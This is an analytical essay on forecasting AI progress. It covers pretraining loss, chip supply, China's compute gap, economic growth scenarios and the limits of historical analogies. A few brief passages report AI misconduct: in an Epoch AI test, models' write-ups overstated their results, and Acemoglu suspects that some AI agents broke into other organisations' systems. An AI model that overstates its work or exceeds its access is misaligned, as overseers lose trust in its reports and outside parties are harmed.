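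Anthropic and OpenAI have both also published their pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Its loss is

the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next),

so a model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. Neither depends on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

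Kaplan's figures show that capability can rise a lot while loss hardly changes. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

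The gains from reinforcement learning also required chips, but someone who followed only pretraining would have missed most of OpenAI's progress for nearly three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that model loss changed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

In February 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times as fast as before, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, the models improved as much in under two months as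 they previously had in a year. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

The loss data alone don't show whether the acceleration came from more chips or better algorithms. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and unused computing capacity almost at once. If so, chips helped cause the acceleration, but a forecaster who counted them would have expected it much earlier.

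The break may also exaggerate the change. The sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Broader measures of capability did not speed up as much. METR researchers later hypothesised that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

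### How far behind should China be?

China is a rough test of resource forecasts because it has abundant electricity but much less access to advanced chips than the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

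How far China appears to trail the United States depends greatly on which resource one counts. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate that China has just over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and the United States has 56. But these figures include data centres of all kinds, and they found that published estimates for China differ 15-fold. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. They expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

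| What one counts | China's position |
|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres | 43% of the American total |
| Computing capacity of the Horinger site | 7% of Colossus 2 |
| Computing capacity of the chips Huawei makes | 4% of Nvidia's |
| Best open-weight model | about 3 months behind |

The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), in which the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared models' benchmark scores. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

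A simple calculation shows how surprising this gap is. If the leader has R times as much compute and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a follower with equally good algorithms should be

ln(R) / ln(g) years behind.

Horinger's figure of 7% gives an R of about 14. If the number of chips tripled each year and nothing else improved, the follower would be 2.4 years behind. If effective compute grew 18-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, it would be 11 months behind. The three-month lag is much shorter than either of these. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though Amazon spends more on data centres than almost any other company.

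However, Chinese companies used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad as well as their own country's chips. The United States began to restrict this access in November 2026. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost the access entirely. This is evidence that chips affect the speed of progress.

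A company can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This takes much less compute than working out independently how to produce such outputs, so part of a Chinese model's ability may come from computation done in American data centres. The follower saves the most compute when it is close behind the leader and the leader sells access to its models.

The three-month figure also compares only publicly available models. American companies have stronger unreleased models, including one that appears in OpenAI's loss data. If those models were another three months ahead, the real gap would be six months.

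These corrections bring the test's result closer to what a resource forecaster would expect, so China's progress doesn't show that chips are unimportant. But the corrections depend on contracts with foreign data centres, the use of rivals' outputs and the secrets of American companies, none of which appear in a count of a country's chips.

### Forecasts that data and power would run out

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that AI companies would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and predicted that models would start training on roughly all of it between 2026 and 2032. They chose a later date partly because new research showed that carefully filtered web pages could replace much of the text they had counted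 as high quality.

The first deadline has passed, and the loss of OpenAI's models has since fallen faster than before. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures in support of its title. The period given in the revised forecast has only just begun, and since companies keep their training data secret, outsiders can't tell how much of the available data they have used.

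A count of the available text also doesn't reflect how much better companies have become at choosing what to train on. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected a public training method and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using the 2025 data instead of the 2019 data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods cut it only 3.7-fold. Like Jevons with coal, Villalobos and colleagues were counting a resource whose usefulness was changing quickly.

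Companies have also found training material besides public text. In reinforcement learning, a model can practise on mathematical problems or programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. Running out of public text might therefore slow progress without ending it.

Electricity has so far limited where and how quickly companies can build data centres, but it has not stopped growth. In November 2024 the consultancy Gartner predicted that power shortages would restrict 40% of AI data centres by 2027. It is too early to judge that prediction, but construction has continued rapidly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months after August 2024, growing roughly ninefold by June 2026. An earlier forecast, made by Huber and Mills in 1999, greatly overestimated how much electricity computers would use.

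China has more spare electricity than the United States but has not taken the lead in AI. Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026) describe China's huge investment in power supply and suggest that it could help narrow the gap. It may do so if China can make or buy enough chips to use the power. For now, American companies get more computing from each gigawatt because their chips are more efficient.

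### Efficiency gains also need chips

A company whose supply of chips and power stopped growing could still look for better algorithms. But how quickly it found them could depend on how much compute it had, which is the strongest argument for using resources to forecast capability. Although Kaplan believes that algorithms have driven most recent progress, he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

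Researchers need computers to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In a formula Tadepalli uses, a company that doubled its research labour but kept the same number of chips for experiments would speed up progress only 1.46-fold (2^0.55). Doubling both would double the speed. METR attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to the use of AI in that research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably bought more compute for experiments to keep up with its more productive researchers, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. The formula's exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this formula.

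The evidence from individual inventions is more mixed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek had used, and estimated the computation used to develop each. Among the improvements that needed substantial resources, the amount required doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically.

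Some algorithms also save much computation only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations but 4-fold in one of 10^25. Someone who measured efficiency in ever larger runs would record steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody had invented anything since that design. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises a study that claims this happened with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. On that view, efficiency would have grown much less if companies had not kept buying chips.

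Patel and Han's results are consistent with this. If their two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. Their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26. But they tested only pretraining and publicly known methods, so scale may not be the only reason their figure is so far below sixfold. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency gains were the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

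If algorithmic efficiency depends on scale, it does not grow independently of physical compute, the other factor in effective compute. In the earlier illustration, efficiency alone contributed a 36-fold rise over two years. A company that stopped buying chips might get far less than that. This weakens the case for treating algorithms as a substitute for chips, but the number of chips is still a poor forecast of capability, because two companies with the same number can have algorithms of very different quality.

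AI companies behave as if chips matter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been roughly tripling each year. These sums pay for experiments and serving customers as well as training new models, so they don't measure how much compute each new model needs.

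### What the supply of chips does forecast

Resources are a much better guide to how much AI people can use than to how capable it will be. For a given model,

tokens per second = useful operations per second / operations per token.

Suppose a company has a million chips that each perform 10^14 useful operations a second, and its model needs 200 billion operations per token. The company can produce 500 million tokens a second, enough to run ten million AI agents at once if each uses 50 tokens a second. A real company can measure each of these numbers for its current model, though a more efficient model would let it run more agents on the same chips.

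Demand can exceed this capacity even when efficiency is improving. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. During a shortage, the number of chips helps determine prices, waiting times, usage limits and which customers get the best model. The leading companies can ease a shortage by taking chips from other uses, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

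The supply of chips also affects how well a model performs for each user. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) explains that many models give better answers when they do more computation on a task, and that some keep improving well beyond the most computation they used on any one task in training. A company with many spare chips can therefore get better results from its model than most of its customers could afford. A Chinese company might match an American model within months but still lack the chips to run its own model for as many people, or for as long on each problem.

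Resource forecasts are most reliable over the time it takes to build a data centre. Cottier and Bye could project the Horinger site's capacity to 2028 partly because construction is visible from space. Such evidence can also help predict how much electricity a region's data centres will need and which companies will be able to attempt the largest training runs. It does little to help predict better training methods, which can allow a data centre that is already running to produce more capable models.

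## The argument that AI has no close precedent

People who think that history is a poor guide to AI usually reason like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. It is arriving within a few years.
3. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades.
4. So governments, schools, courts and firms have never had to adapt to one this quickly.

Some people go beyond this argument about speed and make a stronger claim about what AI can do. With steam engines, motors and computers, people still had to invent the next machine and rebuild the factory or office around it, and much of each productivity lag was the time this took. If AI can do the inventing and reorganising too, the lags of earlier technologies are little help in estimating how long AI's lag will be.

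### The economists' letter

The open letter *We Must Act Now*, from July 2026, is a cautious version of the argument and is reprinted in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signers say that AI "may" become radically more powerful and that this "could" transform the economy, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. Only the last of the letter's four sentences is unconditional. In it, the signers say that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to steer AI in a direction that complements people.

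Nearly 2,000 people signed the statement within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. In Axios's view, the organisers got such broad agreement by keeping the statement "tight and vague".

A signature on the letter is weak evidence of how soon the signer expects AI to have its effects. The economist Daron Acemoglu signed, but published an essay the same month arguing that AI's effects will appear slowly. According to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely within ten years. He supported the letter to turn companies away from building AI that displaces workers and towards AI that helps them.

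The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and thought that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. These examples are relevant only if earlier technologies are a guide to AI, which the letter's organisers doubt. But if the organisers are right, Cochrane's complaint about ignorance is stronger, because a government without a precedent has less idea which policies will work. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement that "we are driving in the fog". Korinek argued in the same announcement that waiting for certainty means arriving too late.

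### Is AI really faster?

The claim that AI is arriving in years while earlier technologies took decades compares different stages of a transition. Steam, electricity and computers took decades to go from first commercial use to a visible surge in productivity. The few years for AI cover the time from ChatGPT's release until most working-age Americans used generative AI.

AI has gained users faster than the PC did, but its transition isn't over, so nobody can say yet whether it will raise productivity faster too. An observer in 1955, four years after companies first sold electronic computers, could not have known that the productivity surge was still forty years away.

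The speed at which the technology has improved is a better reason to think AI is different. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and two other leading models scored about 21%. By comparison, it took about a century for British steam engines to need only a sixth as much coal for the same amount of work.

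A score like this can jump without an equally large jump in ability, because a project counts only if the whole result is good enough. An agent that gets each step of a ten-step project right 80% of the time will finish 0.8^10, or about 11%, of such projects without a mistake. At 95% per step, it will finish about 60%. Still, clients pay for finished projects, so the jump in the score is what matters to them.

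The index covers self-contained jobs that a client has already described and can send to a stranger. It is strong evidence that AI can do more than fragments of a job, but much weaker evidence that a hospital or ministry could reorganise itself as quickly.

Institutions have also faced sudden changes that did not come from a general-purpose technology. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and observes that societies eventually absorbed them all. At least two of these were fast, the Black Death in Europe (1347 to 1351) and nuclear weapons (from 1945). But the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, so it is not very reassuring that society absorbed it. Nuclear weapons never entered ordinary workplaces. Neither case shows that institutions can cope with a technology that changes most jobs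 within a few years.

Makrehchi compares AI's risks to those of nuclear technology, its effect on work to that of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread to that of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. If it takes that many precedents to describe AI, no single one is close. Each can still help forecast one part of the transition.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case against treating AI as a break with history. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

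They group the stages of a transition into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal where law professors review new scholarship, gives a legal example. Creating a better language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion can be slow even when the tool is excellent, because a firm has to decide who checks the results, who is liable for mistakes, and what to charge when work it used to bill by the hour takes ten minutes.

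In Jotwell's summary, Narayanan and Kapoor regard most advances in generative AI so far as invention, with a little innovation, and diffusion as a distant goal. That looks wrong if diffusion means having users, but it is easier to defend if diffusion means that people rely on the technology, since AI assists only about one working hour in twenty.

Korinek, who now leads research on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic, accepts the distinction between ability and use. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Korinek says that even if AI can do amazing things, it will have no economic impact if nobody uses it. So the disagreement is mainly about how long innovation and diffusion will take.

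One reply, the 2026 essay *ai is not normal technology* on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the view is false.

A more serious objection is that the stages may not stay separate. If an AI agent can write the legal research tool, move a law firm's documents into it and teach the staff to use it, a better model would speed up innovation and diffusion as well as invention. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that a breakthrough tomorrow should not weaken their case, but that claim holds only if better models do little to speed up the later stages.

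By November 2026 they were putting more emphasis on how much AI would change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study what limits AI's effects on society. They describe advanced AI as a "transformative general-purpose technology" and think that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change". But they still expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI's capabilities. They attribute the opposing view, that superintelligence will remove such limits, to many heads of AI companies, and call it "technological determinism".

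The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) introduced Narayanan as someone who thinks AI is close enough to past technologies that "we have a road map to deal with it". History shows the usual obstacles, such as old equipment, missing skills and unsuitable rules, but not how long each will take to overcome this time. That is presumably one reason to set up an organisation to study them.

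### Acemoglu and Gans on slowing AI down

In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on the social network X, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects the posts.

Acemoglu first asked whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". Companies train AI to meet targets that nobody can specify completely, and Acemoglu suspects this is why some AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems. Gans describes Acemoglu's solution as confining AI to safe areas and treating it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool.

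Gans replied that an AI system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that walls would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few organisations. Gans thinks most people would not know about AI if governments had taken this approach from the start. Gans would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with flawed people.

Societies dealt with many earlier technologies the way Gans prefers. Steam boilers, for example, exploded for decades before inspections became routine. This approach works if there is enough time between the first accidents and widespread use, and people who think AI has no precedent doubt that there will be enough time with AI.

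Harm from AI can come sooner than productivity gains, because an AI agent can break into a website without any firm reorganising its work. Defences can therefore be urgent even if firms adopt AI slowly, as Acemoglu expects.

The exchange also shows that the speed of AI's arrival is partly a political choice, because governments that built Acemoglu's walls would slow it. Acemoglu then asked who should make such decisions. He argues that if AI is even half as important as people say, democratic institutions rather than experts should decide its direction. But a country can slow AI at home without slowing it elsewhere.

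### How slow steps limit fast ones

Acemoglu's essay uses speech recognition as an example of how long a good technology can take to become useful. In 1997 the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate, but consumers hardly benefited for the next twenty years. Acemoglu blames company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. The accuracy was also less impressive than it sounds, because a 300-word page would contain about 15 wrong words, and finding and correcting them could take much of the time that dictation had saved.

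A simple formula shows how much the slow parts of a job matter. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that took one hour now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours, so

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, the part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI does 80% of an hour-long job ten times as fast, the whole job takes 16.8 minutes, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20% would still take 12 minutes, so the job could never become more than five times as fast.

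| Share of work AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

*Total speed-up of the whole job.*

Once AI is fast, extending it to more of the work helps more than making it faster. In the 80% row, going from 10 to 100 times as fast raises the total speedup from 3.6 to only 4.8. Extending AI from 80% to 95% of the work, at the original tenfold speed, raises the total to 6.9. The checking that Frey worries about is one reason some work remains for people. Those who expect AI to break with all precedent are in effect predicting that it will do close to 100% of the work.

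The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a large gap of this kind in software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast, the formula gives a total speed-up of 1.3 times when coding is 36% of the work. On those figures, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

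The formula fits this case only loosely because it assumes that each release needs the same amount of code as before. Code grew more than releases did, so programmers must have put more code into each release or written code that they did not release. Downloads did not keep pace either, so demand for more software may be another limit.

The formula also depends on the steps of the job staying the same, but a firm can redesign the work and drop some of them. New firms can avoid old procedures and take customers from established ones. Factory owners found it easier to take full advantage of electric motors in new plants than in old ones, and AI could make it much cheaper to start a business. An economy might therefore adapt faster than its existing organisations. New firms would still need licences, customers' trust and, in fields such as medicine, evidence that takes years to collect.

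The research organisation RAND simulated economic growth with AI that only assists people and with AI that can replace them completely. Annual growth was an average of 3.8 percentage points higher with full replacement. The median difference was smaller, at 2.6 points, so some very high results pulled up the average. RAND treats its results as an upper bound because it assumed that companies succeed in building and using safe advanced AI.

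### Can AI speed up its own invention?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest form of automation, a process that has lasted at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to steam, electricity and computer chips. Growth rates were fairly constant during this automation for most of the twentieth century, so even much more automation in offices and factories would not necessarily accelerate growth. The paper also considers what would happen if AI automated the production of new ideas, which could have a very different effect.

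A common model of research, in simplified form, is

growth rate of technology = c × R / A^β,

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a β of 2.86 for the whole economy. Each time technology doubles, society then needs 2^2.86, or about 7.3, times as much research effort to keep it growing at the same rate.

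Feedback arises if better technology also increases research effort. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort could double each time efficiency doubles. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
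|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | 12 | 18 | 27 | 41 |
| 7.3 times | 12 | 44 | 160 | 583 |

*Months per doubling, if AI does all the research and the first doubling takes a year.*

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Economists call this a singularity, though physical limits would stop the process much sooner.

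It isn't clear which row describes AI research. Algorithms have improved much faster than technology in general, which suggests that the difficulty of improving them rises more slowly than the 7.3 in the bottom row implies. But AI companies have also increased their research effort very quickly, which could explain much of the progress.

A shortage of chips for experiments could also cancel the acceleration. According to Greenblatt's formula, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips speeds up progress only 1.46-fold. In the top row, the second doubling would then take 12.3 months instead of 9. More efficient algorithms might offset part of this delay by reducing the number of chips each experiment needs.

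Direct tests suggest that AI was not yet good at this kind of research in autumn 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

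This was one task, and AI has been much more inventive on others. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow. Mathematics may suit AI better because a computer can check a proof cheaply, whereas testing a new training method requires expensive experiments.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. But its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

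But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes the interview.

Both statements could be true. If models become harder to improve as they get better, AI might have to do more and more of the research just to keep progress steady. The October figures are better evidence than a remark in an interview, but they are older. Makrehchi suggests that AI will have broken with the historical pattern if systems, without human oversight, materially improve their own training or use. Google DeepMind had not reached that point in October, when people were involved in nearly nine out of ten code changes.

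### Growth scenarios and past booms

Anthropic's three scenarios for American growth in 2030 depend mainly on how quickly AI improves and how widely people use it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14% of the work in the economy in mid-2026, and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of the total. They assume three different levels for 2030.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
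|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on affected work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in output that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
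| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

*Three scenarios for the United States (Korinek and colleagues).*

The share of work that AI affects would have to grow about threefold in three and a half years to reach the modest scenario, and 21-fold to reach the extreme one. AI-assisted working hours grew about 1.5-fold in the year and a half to mid-2026, a pace that would produce about 2.7-fold growth over three and a half years. Hours are an imperfect measure when AI agents work alone, but growth so far is closest to the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues don't think current data rule out any of the three scenarios, because they hardly differ until after 2027.

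Growth of 5.4%, as in the substantial scenario, would be only a little faster than the 4.7% the American economy reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. More unusually, workers' share of national income would fall by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

Korinek and colleagues call the extreme scenario's growth unprecedented, and it would be for a peacetime economy as rich as the United States. American output grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, according to official figures, but the country was mobilising for war and still had many unemployed workers at the start. In the Bennett School of Public Policy article, Coyle compares the extreme scenario with China's growth over a quarter of a century. China averaged only about 10% a year, even though it could copy technology that richer countries had already developed.

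The extreme scenario also differs from the boom in American factories in the 1920s, when output rose by 64% with only 8% more capital. In the extreme scenario, the whole economy would have 56% more capital in 2030 than without AI, so much of the growth would come from building data centres and other equipment. If companies found it harder to expand that quickly, output would be only 21% higher than without AI, and the average wage would be 9% lower.

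Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide for general readers, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Yet faster research contributes very little in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because AI raises research budgets only by the same percentage as it raises output, and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. New ideas in the model also don't improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues include self-improvement only indirectly, by assuming that AI becomes very capable.

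They think their estimate of the research effect is probably too low, and more than one outside economist who reviewed the work agreed. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

Coyle mainly criticizes studies like this for concentrating on how much AI can produce and seldom asking what people will want it for. In the mid-nineteenth century, an hour of good reading light cost about three hours' wages. By the late twentieth century, it cost less than half a second's wages. Electricity generation is now about 2% of the British economy, and printing is 0.5%. Both are essential, but neither drives growth any more. Coyle expects the same to happen to AI, with more of the economy's value coming from trust and human relationships.

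The model already includes part of this effect by assuming that as AI makes some work cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to work that AI can't do. That is why wages outside office and professional jobs end up 34% higher in the extreme scenario than without AI. But the model leaves out the possibility that people who lose their jobs will spend less, which may give firms less reason to produce more, however capable their AI is.

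A technology may also have added a lot to growth even if its share of the economy shrank. People spend little on light today because it became so cheap, which made them much better off. Coyle's examples are stronger evidence that AI can't drive growth indefinitely than that it won't cause a boom.

Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how much richer people will be, instead of how fast the economy will grow. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds dramatic but takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6% a year. They also point out that double-digit growth would require someone to buy all the extra output, and that cyberattacks using AI could destroy some of the gains. They have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would lose if even one year matched 2030 in the extreme scenario.

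## How much a historical analogy can forecast

People forecast from history by finding past cases that resemble the new one and expecting it to turn out similarly. This works best when there are many similar cases with known outcomes. The best-documented precedents for AI are steam, factory electricity and the computer, and three cases are too few to give a useful date for the transition.

### Reference classes and structured analogies

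In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who plan a project think too much about its details and too little about how similar projects went. They recommended starting from the record of those similar projects, called a reference class. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this advice into a way of setting budgets in which planners collect similar finished projects, see how far each went over budget, and raise the new estimate accordingly.

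Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story of Kahneman's. Kahneman was helping design a course for Israeli high schools, and his team expected to finish its proposal in 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member of the team how similar groups had done. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The project took eight years. The man's memory was useful because he knew of many similar projects, and it was clear when each had started and finished.

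Green and Armstrong wanted a method for situations with fewer parallels. They asked experts to list as many similar past cases as they could, rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast, regardless of the expert's own prediction.

They tested this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, and they disguised the conflicts that experts might have recognised.

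| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| – expert recalled one case | 53 | 38% |
| – expert recalled two or more | 44 | 56% |
| – two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

*Averages across the eight conflicts (Green and Armstrong).*

In 22 cases, experts predicted an outcome that their own analogies did not support, and they were right 25% of the time. The researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time. In a companion study of unaided experts, described in INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, high-confidence forecasts were right less often (28%) than low-confidence ones (41%).

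The 46% figure somewhat overstates the accuracy of forecasting by analogy. Some of the experts Green and Armstrong asked for analogies could not think of any, and their 44 forecasts were counted as unaided judgement. Counting them as forecasts by analogy would lower that method's accuracy to about 42%. The researchers also did not assign experts to methods at random, and people who can recall several similar cases may simply know more about the subject.

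Even so, the results suggest that several analogies are better than one, and that first-hand knowledge helps. AI forecasters can have first-hand knowledge only of recent technologies such as the computer and the internet, because nobody alive remembers the arrival of steam power.

### Choosing an analogy to suit the conclusion

The historian Ernest May argued in 1973 that American policymakers often used history badly because they seized on the first parallel that came to mind. May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later recommended listing the similarities and differences between past and present before drawing any lesson.

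Green and Armstrong suspect that people look for an analogy that supports their forecast and stop once they find one. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on a comparison with the British port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most similar site, and looked for no others. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

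Forecasters can easily choose a precedent for AI that fits what they already expect. Someone who expects slow change can correctly cite the 80 years that steam took to raise productivity noticeably, and someone who expects fast change can correctly cite Ford, which developed its moving assembly line in a year. One safeguard is to list the cases in writing, with the reason for including each, before looking up how long they took.

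### Three lags and a straight line

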